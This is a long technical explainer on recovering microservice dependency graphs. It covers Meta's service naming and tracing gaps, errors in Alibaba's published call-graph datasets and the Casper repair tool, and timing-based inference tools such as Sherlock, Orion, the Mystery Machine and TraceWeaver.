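### What counts as a service?

At Meta, a service is a unit of software that has defined endpoints and meets one business need, such as caching a feed of photos. The team that builds it chooses its name. Huye and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves plenty of room for interpretation, and they found that many service names did not fit the definition.

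On an average day, 60% of the service names consisted of "inference_platform", a model type and a random number. They came from a platform that hosts machine-learning models for teams across the company. Its engineers had given each team's model its own service name so that Meta's scheduler, the software that assigns programs to machines, could run and scale each model separately. As a result, this single-purpose platform appears in the graph as thousands of services.

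Other large systems appear as a single service. One schedules machine-learning training and has more than 270,000 instances under one name. Databases and some other platforms also do their own scheduling and monitoring under one name. The front end, www, is older than Meta's division into services and still runs as one program with many purposes.

The same software can produce very different graphs depending on how its services are named. Suppose the shop's Catalogue starts using 100 machine-learning models to recommend products. If the models share one name, the graph grows to six services and seven arrows, with a density of 23%. If each model has its own name, the graph has 105 services and 106 arrows, with a density of 1%. If the shop also retrains the models weekly and gives them new random numbers in their names, 100 services appear and 100 disappear every week.

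Huye and colleagues removed the two systems that distorted their results most, the model-hosting platform and the training scheduler, and recalculated:

| | All services | Without the two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 18,500 | 7,400 |
| Instances | over 12 million | 11.2 million |
| Median instances per service | 34 | 8 |
| Median number of callers | 4 | 3 |
| Median number of services called | 4 | 6 |
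| Largest number of callers | 14,084 | 2,968 |
| Largest number of services called | 5,865 | 1,069 |

Without the two systems, the vault is no longer at the top, because 78% of its callers belonged to them. The top service is now a counting service that helps enforce rate limits (caps on how often something may happen). The remaining graph is denser but still sparse. Its services call 15 others on average, so it has at most about 115,000 arrows and a density of about 0.2%.

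Even 7,400 is not the true number of services, because the researchers found no systematic way to identify names that don't fit the definition and removed only the two worst cases they had noticed. The count still includes www and the databases as one service each. Huye's dissertation explains the odd names as workarounds. Meta's infrastructure treats everything as a service, so a team whose software needs different treatment can sometimes get it by choosing its names cleverly.

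An edge into www, like one into Uber's gateways, may be correct but give an engineer very little information about what the caller needs. The list of model names is too detailed, with thousands of entries where an engineer might want only one.

### How quickly the names change

During the 22 months, 180,000 new service names appeared, an average of about 270 a day, and 89.7% of them later disappeared. A name counted as new on the first day it appeared in the log and as retired after the last, so renaming a service would count as one retirement and one creation.

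The model-hosting platform accounts for most of this churn because it starts and stops services at its users' request. Of the names from the two unusual systems, 54% lasted less than a week and none lasted the full 22 months. Among ordinary services, 7.7% lasted less than a week and 40% lasted the full period.

Uber's half-life of 1.5 years would leave about 43% of services after 22 months, compared with Meta's 40%. Meta's figure is a share of all ordinary services that ever appeared in the log, including those created near the end, so more than 40% of those that existed at the start must have survived. Meta's ordinary services may therefore last somewhat longer than Uber's, though Uber doesn't say exactly what it counted as the end of a service.

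A map of Meta's ordinary services would go out of date much more slowly than a map of all its services, as long as someone had first identified the ordinary ones. An operator who reads only the headline number would miss this difference and conclude that a map of Meta becomes useless within days.

The number of instances also almost doubled in 22 months, according to Huye and colleagues, although their fitted growth rate (0.052% of the final total per day) implies an increase closer to half. Among ordinary services, the number of names rose at nearly the same rate as the number of instances, so they attribute the growth to new services rather than extra copies of old ones. This kind of growth makes a dependency graph harder to maintain, because each new service adds at least one node, while extra copies would leave the graph unchanged.

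### Where the traces stop

A trace should follow a request to the last service it reaches, but many branches of Meta's traces end early. A profile may have reached its limit on how much data it can record, the tracing system may have dropped some records, or the next service may have no instrumentation. Traces of slow requests may also be incomplete because Canopy, which assembles traces from incoming records, closes a trace after a period with no new ones. Records that arrive later go into a separate batch, and the programs that analyse traces may use only the first batch.

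When a branch of a trace breaks off, the caller's record still shows that it sent a message. Canopy uses this to add an inferred block, a placeholder for the missing service. The caller's record sometimes names that service. If it is a database, little is lost, because databases usually don't call other services. But most inferred blocks in the study were unidentified, so the researchers could recover neither the service nor anything it called.

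Deep branches were cut short most often. In the ranking traces, 80% of the paths that reached the third level of calls ended there in an inferred block, and the researchers could not identify any of these blocks as databases.

However, the average ranking trace is only 2.3 levels deep, so most of these traces never reach the level where the losses are worst. Traces from the other two profiles are also shallow, averaging 2.6 levels for Ads and 3.8 for Fetch, and their broken branches are mostly deeper than that.

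This is reassuring about the typical trace but less so about the graph, for two reasons. The researchers measured depth on the same damaged traces, so a six-level path counts as three levels if the recording stopped there. The average also counts every trace equally, though traces vary greatly in size. Half of the ranking traces contain four blocks or fewer, while the mean is 628, so the smaller half contains at most 0.3% of all the blocks. Most traces could therefore be intact even if much of the recorded work belongs to damaged ones. Large traces at Meta are mainly wide, with one service making hundreds of calls, so the loss may still be modest, but the paper doesn't estimate how many calls were missed.

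Collecting more traces can make up for sampling but not for missing instrumentation, because every trace that reaches an uninstrumented service stops there. Meta's log covers every deployed service, so it may contain the missing dependency, but it can't show that a ranking request used it.

Huye's later dissertation proposes repairing broken traces with "bridges", in which each request carries a compact record of the calls that led to it. If the tracing system drops a block in the middle, the surviving blocks further along contain enough information to reconnect the trace. A prototype added roughly 50 bytes or less to each span. Bridges can restore the shape of the trace but not the names of the missing services, and they work only if every service passes the record along. Tests of how accurately they restore the shape were still under way in February 2026.

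The dissertation suggests that tracing systems lose the most data when they are overloaded, because companies prioritize serving customers. If so, traces are least complete during an outage, when engineers most need them.

### How well a caller's name predicts its calls

If services behaved very regularly, a few traces would be enough to learn what each one calls. Huye and colleagues tested this by asking how well the combined name of a service and an endpoint, such as "Checkout, pay", alone predicts the calls that follow.

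Between 54% and 72% of names, depending on the profile, called either nothing or only one thing. All of these were databases or services that call databases.

For the remaining names, the number of calls varied, and the name predicted it poorly. In the Fetch and ranking traces, most of these calls went to databases. A service that loads 20 notifications may need many more database calls than one that loads two, even though both have the same dependencies.

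Names were better at predicting which services a caller would use. Suppose that in 70 of the shop's 100 recorded payments, Checkout calls Payments and Accounts, and in the rest it calls Payments alone or some unusual combination. Payments and Accounts are then Checkout's dominant set, the group it calls in more than half of cases. At Meta, 72% of callers in the Fetch traces had a dominant set, as did 80% in the Ads traces and 82% in the ranking traces.

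The other combinations make the graph harder to recover. Callers had an average of 28 different sets in Ads and Fetch and 12 in ranking. The unusual sets consisted mainly of services that the caller used only once, rather than the dominant set with something added. On average, only 27% of the services that a caller ever used appeared in most of its sets. An engineer could therefore learn a caller's normal behaviour from a handful of traces but see only a minority of its dependencies.

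Knowing the set also helps predict whether calls run at the same time, which affects how long a request takes. The researchers scored this by dividing the largest number of calls running at once by the total number of calls, so a service with three of its six calls running together scores 0.5. For the typical Ads caller, the score had a standard deviation of 0.13 across all requests, but only 0.04 among requests that used the same set. This is probably because the services in a set have a fixed relation to one another. For example, a caller may have to fetch a key before it can open a database.

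These results come from one day, although the researchers saw similar patterns on neighbouring days. They suggest that future tools might use these patterns to fill in missing parts of traces. This could work for ordinary requests, but Huye's dissertation warns that the lost calls may be the unusual ones, since unusual behaviour and lost records both tend to occur when a system is under strain. If so, guesses based on past behaviour would be wrong in the cases that matter most.

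### Why the companies' graphs cannot be compared

Huye and colleagues originally wanted to compare Meta with other companies. They reported that the overall designs look alike, and that traces at Meta, Alibaba and ByteDance tend to be small, with the large ones tending to be wide. Uber's traces seemed much deeper, which they thought might be due to its domain-oriented architecture. But Uber's traces start where a request enters the system, whereas Meta's can start partway through and often end early, so some of the difference could come from how the traces are recorded.

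The Meta researchers could not make a more detailed comparison because earlier studies did not define a service or report the number of instances or arrows. Studies of traces also did not report how they sampled requests, whether a trace covered the whole request, or how many records were missing. Each of these had a noticeable effect on the results at Meta.

*Importing the Meta ATC 2023 Trace Summary Data*, a developer's note from June 2026, describes an attempt to load the data Meta released into another program. According to the note, the data has 40.2 million rows, each listing a caller and the set of services it called. The rows have no trace IDs, so an outsider can see individual steps but cannot join them into complete requests.

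Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025) nevertheless compare Meta's graph with Alibaba's in *Complexity at Scale*, using 14 days of Alibaba data with 64,751 services and 543,948 arrows. They found that services at the two companies had very similar numbers of callers and called services, but that Meta's graph was ten times as dense. They suggest that each of Meta's services may do more, and so need more connections.

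That explanation depends on which count of Meta's arrows is right. With 393,622 arrows, Meta's density is about nine times Alibaba's. With 180,000, it is about four times Alibaba's, and most of that gap follows from Alibaba having 3.5 times as many services. At the smaller count, Meta has 9.7 arrows per service, close enough to Alibaba's 8.4 that there is little difference to explain. The Meta data also covers only one day, while the Alibaba data covers two weeks, which gave rare arrows more time to appear. The comparison also uses all 18,500 of Meta's service names, including about 11,000 from the two systems that Huye and colleagues removed.

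Huye was still calling for common definitions and measurement methods in a 2026 dissertation. Without them, a difference between two companies' graphs may reflect how their software works, how their engineers name services, or what their tracing systems record.

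## Alibaba's published call graphs and their contradictions

Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud computing company, has published two sets of call records, one from 2021 and one from 2022. Unlike Meta's released data, they include trace IDs, so anyone can rebuild whole requests from them and check the rows against one another. Huye, Liu and Sambasivan (2024), in *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets*, did this systematically and found that many of the traces contradict themselves. (Darby Huye also led the study of Meta.)

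### What Alibaba released

The 2021 set covers twelve hours and more than 20,000 services. Alibaba sampled 0.5% of requests, which produced over 20 million call graphs. The 2022 set covers 13 days and takes up about two terabytes, including measurements of the machines. Its accompanying notes, by Shutian (2023), in *Microservices (#189)*, also give a total of more than 20 million call graphs, but this figure appears to be carried over from the 2021 set. Huye and colleagues estimate over 13 billion. Ezaz, Khodabandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2024), in *Analyzing Performance Variability in Alibaba’s Microservice Architecture*, counted 40 million requests in the first hour. At that rate, 13 days would produce about 12.5 billion.

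Each row is one service's record of a call it made or received. It contains the trace ID, the time, coded names for the caller and the called service, the endpoint, the type of call and the response time. A call that expects a reply, such as an RPC, should have two rows, one from each side. A database query or a message sent through a queue has only one.

Each row also has a call ID that gives the call's position in the request. The service that receives call 0.1 numbers its own calls 0.1.1, 0.1.2 and so on, and calls made in response to 0.1.2 start at 0.1.2.1. A call ID contains the ID of every call above it, whereas a Jaeger span has only the ID of its immediate parent. The rows therefore record the structure of a request twice, in the call IDs and in the service names.

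Much research uses these records because few alternatives were available. Google published an analysis of its traces but not the traces, and most academic work relied on small test applications. By May 2024, 137 papers had cited the original study of the 2021 data, according to the slides of a talk by Huye and colleagues. Researchers had used the records to simulate realistic workloads, predict response times and compare Alibaba with Google. Uber has also released traces. *Distributed Traces of Microservices Architecture* (Tiwari, 2024) lists two sets, one with 100,000 traces and the other with over 1.5 million.

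The original study, *Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance* (Luo, Xu and Lu, 2021), used seven days of traces, part of which became the 2021 release. Most call graphs were small, but their sizes had a heavy tail. About 10% had more than 40 services and some had over 1,500, according to Tiwari's summary, *Microservice Architecture of Alibaba*. The graphs resembled trees, and many services were hot spots. Luo and colleagues then built a mathematical model that generates artificial call graphs with the same properties. Any errors in the traces could carry over into the model's output.

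### How a bad row produces two graphs

Suppose a customer of the invented shop asks for a refund. Checkout looks up the customer in Accounts and then tells Payments to return the money, and Payments calls Accounts as well. With one row per call for simplicity, the correct record is:

| Call ID | Caller | Called service |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Storefront | Checkout |
| 0.1.1 | Checkout | Accounts |
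| 0.1.2 | Checkout | Payments |
| 0.1.2.1 | Payments | Accounts |

If the tracing system loses call 0.1.2, a program that follows Alibaba's description of the data produces two separate pieces, one running from Storefront through Checkout to Accounts and the other from Payments to Accounts, with no caller above Payments. But call 0.1.2.1 could not have happened without a call 0.1.2, so the two pieces must belong to one connected graph. Losing only one of a call's two rows is much less serious, because the other row still shows which service called which.

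Suppose that no rows are missing, but Checkout fails to increase the number and labels both of its calls 0.1.1. Payments inherits this ID and labels its own call 0.1.1.1. A program that allows only one call per ID keeps the first row for 0.1.1, so the graph depends on the order of the rows in the file. If the row for Accounts comes first, Payments disappears from the graph and Accounts appears to call itself. If the row for Payments comes first, the graph runs from Checkout through Payments to Accounts, and Checkout's own lookup disappears. Huye and colleagues call this a context propagation error. It leaves too many rows under one ID, often with different called services.

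A caller's name can also conflict with the number. If row 0.1.2.1 has Catalogue as the caller, the names give an arrow from Catalogue to Accounts, but the number places the call below Payments. Finally, a name may be blank or appear as "(?)", so an arrow begins or ends at an unknown service. Alibaba mentions this last problem in its notes and suggests looking for the name in the call's other row.

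The share of traces with at least one example of each problem was as follows:

| Problem | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One of a call's two rows is missing | 99.48% | 85.77% |
| A call between two recorded calls is missing | 35.23% | 11.42% |
| Too many rows have the same call ID | 30.16% | 6.86% |
| The caller does not match the call above | 33% | 7.94% |
| One call ID has several called services | 26.84% | 2.56% |
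| A service name is missing | 94.2% | 67.05% |

(The paper's text gives some higher figures, such as 42.18% for traces with surplus rows in 2021, but the slides agree with the table.)

Almost every trace has an error, but the two most common errors usually don't change the graph's shape. About 42% of the 2021 traces and 14% of the 2022 traces had errors that affected their structure. Huye and colleagues conclude from Alibaba's replies to users' questions that lost data and misnumbered calls caused these problems.

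### How Casper repairs a trace

The team's repair program, Casper, uses the names to correct the numbers and the numbers to fill in missing calls. It first copies missing names from a call's other row where it can, then works down the trace one level at a time.

For each call, Casper removes the last number from the ID to find the parent call. If the parent is missing, Casper adds it and repeats this until it reaches a recorded call. It uses the neighbouring rows to infer which services made and received the missing call. For example, if 0.1.2 is missing, Checkout must have made it because Checkout received 0.1, and Payments must have received it because Payments made 0.1.2.1.

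If an ID has too many rows, Casper works out the smallest number of calls to each service that could have produced those rows and gives every call a new ID. In the misnumbered refund, Checkout's calls become 0.1.1-Accounts-1 and 0.1.1-Payments-1. Casper then places the call labelled 0.1.1.1 under 0.1.1-Payments-1, because its caller is Payments and only one call reached Payments.

The minimum is easy to find in the 2022 data. Each call that expects a reply has at most two rows, so n rows mean at least n/2 calls, rounded up. The 2021 data allows a closer estimate, because the called service logs its response time with a minus sign. Three positive rows and one negative row must come from at least three calls, since a call has only one positive row. Times under a millisecond appear as zero, without a sign, so Casper pairs the zeros with each other first. (The formula printed for this step seems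 to contain a slip. For one positive row and three zeros it gives one call, although four rows need at least two.)

### When the records are not enough

If two consecutive calls are missing, Casper can infer that both happened but not which service came between them. Repeated IDs can be harder to handle. If Checkout refunds two cards by calling Payments twice under the same ID, and only one of those calls leads to Accounts, the rows don't show which one, so Casper deletes the call to Accounts and everything below it. It also deletes calls below a repeated ID if rows are missing in between. Finally, it drops a row whose caller doesn't match the call above, unless a repeated ID higher up could explain the mismatch.

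These deletions make sense when reconstructing a single request, but they could remove real arrows from a service dependency graph. In the two-card refund, the deleted row records that Payments called Accounts. An operator who wants only the dependency graph can draw that arrow without knowing where the call fits in the request.

A missing call at the end of a branch leaves no inconsistency to repair. If the tracing system loses call 0.1.2.1, the other three rows form a consistent record of a refund in which Payments never calls Accounts. Calls lost before the first recorded one also leave no inconsistency, because Alibaba's traces can legitimately begin partway through a request.

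### What the repairs changed

Huye and colleagues tested Casper on about 2.2 million traces from 2021 and 5.1 million from 2022. Discarding every trace with a structural inconsistency left 58.32% of the 2021 traces and 86.42% of the 2022 traces. Casper's repairs raised these shares to 83.82% and 98.6%.

They also compared the shapes of the graphs that different methods produced. In this table of averages for 2021, size counts a service once for each time the request calls it, and width is the largest number of calls made by one service:

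| Method | Size | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard traces with structural inconsistencies | 12.22 | 4.84 | 5.30 |
| Cut each branch at the first inconsistency | 15.50 | 4.56 | 5.91 |
| Keep the first row for each call ID | 29.11 | 5.26 | 8.97 |
| Repair with Casper | 33.08 | 6.40 | 10.73 |

Discarding the faulty traces biases the sample heavily toward smaller traces. The averages imply that the discarded traces had a mean size of about 62 after repair, five times that of the traces kept. This is as expected, because a larger request gives the tracing system more chances to make a mistake. Keeping the first row for each ID gives averages much closer to Casper's and the same median size, so this method mostly distorts the larger traces.

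### How the researchers judged accuracy

The paper describes the additional traces as accurately reconstructed, but the researchers checked only whether each trace was internally consistent. They counted a trace as complete if Casper could place every call ID in it, so a trace that had lost its last few calls would pass. They had no independent record of what the requests had done, and they had to assume that the trace IDs were correct. The 83.82% is better read as an upper bound, because the remaining traces certainly have gaps and some of those counted as complete may have undetected gaps.

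A stronger test, which the paper doesn't report, would delete or renumber random rows in clean traces and check whether Casper restored the originals. This would show how well Casper repairs known damage, but not how many calls Alibaba's tracing system had lost without leaving any sign.

The contradictions are visible only because Alibaba records the same structure in two ways. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for tracing, has no such redundancy, and Huye and colleagues warn that services can disappear from its traces without any indication. A set of traces with few contradictions may be more accurate than Alibaba's, or it may contain less information that could conflict. The redundancy also adds overhead, because call IDs get longer with each level and are sent with every message.

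### Studies that used the records unrepaired

Luo and colleagues don't say whether they knew about the inconsistencies or corrected them. Huye and colleagues therefore think the study's measurements of the graphs, and the distributions it suggests for generating artificial ones, may be suspect. The heavy tail is probably real, because Casper makes the large traces larger without changing the median, but the exact distributions are more doubtful. Later data give some support to the finding about hot spots. Winchester and colleagues found that a few services carry most of the workload and a few, often different ones, have most of the dependencies. They also note that the 2021 release covers only twelve hours, which is too short to give much confidence that results based on it are complete.

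Ezaz and colleagues used the first hour of the 2022 data to find the critical path of each request. They deleted every row with an empty field and don't describe repairing the traces' structure. Since about two thirds of the 2022 traces have a missing name, this could have removed calls whose names Casper would have recovered. They grouped requests with identical critical paths and found 91,704 different paths. Some of these could be damaged versions of others, but nobody has repeated the analysis on repaired traces.

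Huye and colleagues recommend the 2022 data over the 2021 data because it has fewer errors, but they suggest testing new tools on both. The datasets also differ in other ways. Among traces that needed no structural repair, the average size was 4.98 in 2022 and 12.22 in 2021, and it is unclear whether the two sets cover the same applications.

To make repairs easier, the DOCC Lab at Tufts University, where Huye's team works, has released Casper's code and copies of both datasets rearranged so that each trace's rows are in a single file. Tiwari's December 2024 catalogue links to these copies, but it lists only sampling and anonymised or removed fields as limitations of Alibaba's data and states that the key relationships are preserved.

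## Microsoft's and Facebook's attempts to infer dependencies from timing

Each row in Alibaba's records is meant to name a caller and the service it called, though the records contain errors. Researchers at Microsoft and Facebook worked on systems that had no such records, so they tried to infer dependencies from the timing of messages and events.

Microsoft's researchers started from network traffic. Operators still use traffic records, which are one source of Netflix's live map. These records show which machines exchanged data, but not why. For example, the machine running the invented shop's Catalogue might contact Accounts to serve a customer or to make a nightly copy of some data, and browsing depends on Accounts only in the first case.

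### Sherlock's ten-millisecond window

Bahl, Chandra and colleagues (2007), in *Towards Highly Reliable Enterprise Network Services Via Inference of Multi-level Dependencies*, described Sherlock, which counts how often two kinds of traffic occur close together. A program on each monitored computer watches its packets. For any two services A and B, it estimates how strongly the use of B depends on A:

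P(A | B) = (uses of B with a use of A in the 10 ms before) / (all uses of B).

For example, a browser may have to look up the shop's address in DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses, before it contacts the shop. If it does this just before 150 of 1,000 visits, the probability is 15%. The figure is below 100% because browsers store addresses they have already looked up.

Some traffic coincides by chance. If a computer contacts service A every 100 ms, about 10% of its visits to any other service will come within 10 ms after a contact with A, even if the two services are unrelated. Sherlock estimates this chance as 10 ms divided by the average interval between contacts, and it keeps a dependency only if the measured probability is much higher. A longer fixed window would catch slower dependencies but also more coincidences. With a 100 ms window, every visit in this example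 would count as following a contact with A.

The team checked Sherlock's graphs for fifteen servers with the system administrators and found them mostly correct apart from a few false dependencies, but did not publish an error count. Sherlock was built mainly to locate faults, and a rough graph may be enough for that. In simulations, it identified the faulty component in about 91% of cases with the correct graph and in 74% after the researchers altered half of the graph's paths, nodes or weights.

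### Orion's delay spikes

*Automating Network Application Dependency Discovery* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) presented Orion, which two of Sherlock's designers helped to build. Orion assumes that if one service depends on another, the delay between their messages should have some typical value.

Orion first records the time of each packet and its header, which gives the sender, receiver and port number but not the content. It then groups packets from the same exchange into a flow, so that a large download doesn't count thousands of times.

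Orion then measures the delay between every two flows at a machine that are less than three seconds apart. On Catalogue's machine, this includes the delay from each incoming request to each later contact with Accounts, whether or not the two are related. Orion sorts these delays into 300 bins, each 10 ms wide.

Suppose the histogram has 3,000 delays. If the two kinds of traffic are unrelated, each bin holds about ten. If Catalogue often contacts Accounts 20 to 30 ms after a request arrives, the bin for that range might hold 400. Orion reports a dependency when a bin's count exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations, which here means more than about 78 delays.

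Noise can also push a bin over the threshold. If the 300 bins varied independently and followed a normal distribution, this would happen for about a third of unrelated pairs. Orion therefore first smooths the distribution with a filter that removes rapid variation between adjacent bins.

Orion needs at least as many delays for each pair of services as there are bins, so it often has to pool data from many users' computers. Results from these computers show which services a user must reach to use another, such as DNS before email. Results from servers show what a service needs to answer its callers, which is closer to what an arrow represents in a service dependency graph.

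### The test on five applications

Unlike the Sherlock team, Chen and colleagues counted the errors. They chose five widely used Microsoft applications: email, chat and calls, an internal website, file storage and a version control system. The owners of these applications had written deployment documents that listed the dependencies, whereas most of the company's more than 3,100 business applications had no such documents.

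For two weeks in January 2008, the team recorded the traffic of 2,048 users' computers and two servers. They also built their own version of Sherlock and tuned it to miss about as many dependencies as Orion did. Adding up the results for the separate applications gives:

| Method | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, users' computers | 35 | 123 | 0 | 22% | 100% |
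| Sherlock (10 ms), users' computers | 33 | 522 | 2 | 6% | 94% |
| Sherlock (100 ms), users' computers | 34 | 432 | 1 | 7% | 97% |
| Orion, servers | 16 | 40 | 2 | 29% | 89% |
| Sherlock (10 ms), servers | 16 | 75 | 2 | 18% | 89% |

Orion made far fewer false reports, but nearly four in five of the dependencies it reported on users' computers were still false. It was useful mainly for narrowing the search. For the chat application, it reduced about 25,000 candidate services to 88, of which 11 were real dependencies.

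The researchers then checked by hand which of the 158 reported services were real dependencies. They used a firewall to block each service in turn and checked whether the application still worked. They cleared any stored data before each test, since a remembered address or login could hide a dependency. This took about one working day and required knowing how to use the applications but not how they worked inside. They could not run the same tests on the servers because they did not control them.

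Chen and colleagues chose to accept false reports to miss fewer real dependencies, because a firewall test can remove a false dependency but can't recover one that has been dropped from the list. However, the recall of 100% covers only the dependencies in the owners' documents, which served as the ground truth. If a dependency was absent from both the documents and Orion's output, the researchers would have counted it as correctly rejected and would not have blocked it to check.

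Some of the false dependencies came from users' habits. Many ran the chat and email programs at the same time, so chat appeared to depend on email. The two missed dependencies were on the servers. In one case, unrelated indexing traffic between the same two services hid the spike. In the other, the spike was visible on the graph but too small to cross the threshold.

Orion needed between 10,000 and 300,000 flows, or two to nine days of traffic, before its results stabilized. That wait is acceptable for office applications whose dependencies stay the same for weeks. At Meta, where many of the short-lived machine-learning services lasted less than a week, some would have disappeared before Orion could map them.

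Orion, like Uber's sampling, would probably also miss a backup that applications contact only in an emergency. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of such a backup to explain why companies need dependency maps. Administrators recycled a backup database because no document mentioned its purpose, and when the main database later failed, so did the applications that relied on it.

Microsoft's IT department began deploying Orion and planned to extend it to over 1,000 services within six months. But *NSDMiner* (Natarajan, 2011) still described earlier traffic-based tools as either too hard to tune or full of errors.

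### How the Mystery Machine deletes false orderings

*The Mystery Machine* (Chow, Meisner and colleagues, 2014) investigated why some Facebook pages loaded slowly. Facebook had no company-wide tracing at the time, and most of its programs kept logs, but in different formats. The team spent about one person-month giving the log entries a common format and a shared request ID. The logs then showed which events belonged to the same request, but not which event had caused which.

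The Mystery Machine divides each request into segments, the intervals between consecutive log entries for the same task. It starts by assuming that every possible relationship between segments is real, then deletes each one that a trace contradicts. The simplest relationship is order: A comes before B if B never starts until A has finished. (The program also looks for segments that never overlap and for series of segments that handle items in the same order.)

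Suppose Storefront needs a customer's details from Accounts and a list of products from Catalogue before it can draw a page. It asks Accounts first and Catalogue 12 ms later, without waiting for Accounts to reply. Two traces record these times in milliseconds:

| Trace | Accounts works | Catalogue works | Storefront draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 | 12–30 | 30–50 |
| 2 | 0–20 | 12–28 | 28–45 |

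Three segments have six possible orderings, two for each pair. Trace 1 rules out three of them: Catalogue before Accounts, drawing before Accounts, and drawing before Catalogue. Accounts happened to finish before Catalogue started, so the false ordering of Accounts before Catalogue remains. In trace 2, Accounts is slower and overlaps with Catalogue, so the program deletes this ordering too. The remaining two are correct, because Storefront draws the page after both Accounts and Catalogue finish.

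If Accounts were almost always fast, the false ordering could survive for a long time. Suppose a fraction q of requests would contradict it. By the same arithmetic as for Uber's sampled traces, the chance that none of n traces does so is (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Requests that contradict the ordering | After 1,000 traces | After 100,000 | After 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
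| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 90% | 27% |

The resulting error is the opposite of Uber's: the model keeps a false dependency instead of missing a real one.

A trace can test a proposed ordering of two segments only if it contains both. If one request in 10,000 includes a refund, only about 130 of 1.3 million traces can test an ordering within the refund process.

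Chow and colleagues used 1.3 million requests for Facebook's home page, collected over 30 days. Contradictions became less frequent as they added traces, which they took as evidence that the program was converging on the true relationships. That inference is reasonable for common behaviour, but the rate of contradictions would also level off if traces seldom contradicted the remaining false orderings.

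The team could not check the whole model, but they confirmed specific relationships in two complicated parts of it by reading code, adding automatic checks and asking the engineers responsible. The paper reports 2,583 identified relationships among the 42 segments of one part and 10,458 among the 84 segments of the other. Both figures are exactly three times the number of pairs of segments, and each pair starts with three simple hypotheses (either order, or no overlap). Since two opposite orders can't both be true, the figures may be counts of the hypotheses the program considered rather than those that survived.

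The program also has to restart its analysis from time to time. If engineers make Catalogue wait for Accounts, the program will already have ruled out that ordering based on older traces, so it can find the new dependency only through a fresh analysis of newer traces. Any component that logs nothing is missing from the model.

### Matching requests one by one

Recent tools try to reconstruct something more detailed, the trace of a single request, without changing the services or relying on a shared request ID. Many collect timings with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system.

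DeepFlow, described in *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow* (Shen, 2023), uses threads, the separate lines of work within a program, to match calls to requests. According to *TraceWeaver* (Ashok, Harsh and colleagues, 2024), it assumes that a thread works on one request at a time, so it links any call the thread sends to the last message the thread received. This fails when one thread hands work to another, as in programs that use the common RPC systems gRPC and Thrift. It also fails when a thread starts a second request while the first is waiting for a disk. When the thread resumes the first request and makes a call, DeepFlow assigns that call to the second.

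TraceWeaver matches requests by their delays instead. Suppose two requests reach Catalogue at 0 and 10 ms, and two calls leave for Accounts at 6 and 14 ms. The average arrival time is 5 ms and the average departure time is 10 ms, so the average delay is 5 ms, whichever request caused which call. TraceWeaver combines this average with a rough estimate of how much delays vary. It then finds the set of matches that fits best overall, uses those matches to improve its estimate of the delays, and repeats. It rules out impossible matches, such as a call that leaves before its request arrives.

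On test applications, it reconstructed traces with 93% accuracy, compared with 70% for the best alternative. On data from Alibaba, accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%, but the researchers measured this against Alibaba's own traces, some of which contradict themselves. The comparison may also understate DeepFlow's accuracy, because the researchers often lacked the thread information DeepFlow needs. In those cases, their version of it treated all requests as if a single thread had handled them.

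Accuracy falls as traffic increases because more requests overlap. If Catalogue takes 50 ms per request and receives ten requests a second, it is working on half a request on average. At 1,000 requests a second, it is working on 50 at once, and a call to Accounts could belong to any of them. Ashok and colleagues simulated heavier traffic by spacing Alibaba's requests closer together. Every method they tested became less accurate, though their own tool, TraceWeaver, lost the least accuracy. They also warn that TraceWeaver can't handle services whose calls are highly unpredictable.

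TraceWeaver needs a dependency graph as an input, so it cannot replace one. If the operator does not supply the graph, TraceWeaver infers it in a test environment by sending requests one at a time and artificially delaying the calls that follow. It then deletes any ordering that the observed calls contradict, much as the Mystery Machine does. A call that never occurs in the test environment will be missing from the graph, and TraceWeaver will not look for it in live traffic.

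Errors in timing-based inference matter more for some purposes than others. If the inference swaps two customers' calls from Catalogue to Accounts, the dependency graph summed over all requests is still correct. But an inspector who wants to know why Accounts released one customer's details would be looking at the wrong request.

Later tools rely less on guessing. *ChainScope* (Hong, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) uses eBPF to add a trace ID to packets as they leave a machine, which works even when the traffic is encrypted. This makes the link between two services explicit, but the link inside a service, from an incoming request to the calls it causes, still has to be inferred. The basic version of ChainScope assumes that the thread that receives a request stays responsible for it. Extra components for particular programming languages and for gRPC handle some of the exceptions.

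Hong and colleagues report up to 2.2 times the accuracy of existing tools in complex cases. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, at least one of those tools must have been right less than half the time. *FlowScope*, which presents another such tool, also criticises current tools for often distorting traces when many requests run at once. The 93% for TraceWeaver is therefore a poor guide to how such tools will perform on a busy system with many asynchronous calls.

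### Telling association from cause

More data reduces random noise, but it doesn't help when two services respond to the same cause. If Storefront contacts Accounts and then Catalogue for every page, the delays between the two requests will form a spike around a typical value, even if neither Accounts nor Catalogue needs the other. Recording more pages will make the spike clearer. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with chat and email, and considered it harder to solve than noise.

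Telling the two explanations apart requires changing the system and observing what happens. Microsoft's researchers blocked services with a firewall, and TraceWeaver delays calls in a test environment. At TikTok, Dang and colleagues replay requests to a copy of a service and compare the calls it makes with those it makes when idle. Calls that appear in both cases are probably background work.

The distinction is hard to make from records alone. TikTok's engineers examined 1,088 calls that appeared to belong to no request and all looked the same in the company's measurements. About 53% were background work or had been deliberately separated from their requests, while 16% were parts of customers' requests that had lost their identifiers. The rest came from mismatched settings or from helper programs wrongly recorded as services.

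Experiments also miss some dependencies, because they cover only the requests that somebody sends. For example, replaying a day of browsing would not reveal the calls that the shop's services make to process a refund.

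## Nine code-analysis tools tested on seventeen small systems

Static recovery can find a dependency even if no request uses it. In the invented shop, the refund code contains the call from Payments to Accounts whether or not any customer asks for a refund. A tool can also analyze the code in seconds and do so again after every change. How much of the graph it recovers depends largely on how plainly the code identifies the service it calls.

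### From a line of code to an arrow

Suppose the shop's programmers write Checkout in Java with Spring, a popular framework. A static tool needs three steps to discover that Checkout calls Payments. The first is to find the call. Spring programs often send requests through a standard object called RestTemplate, so the tool searches Checkout's code for places that use one.

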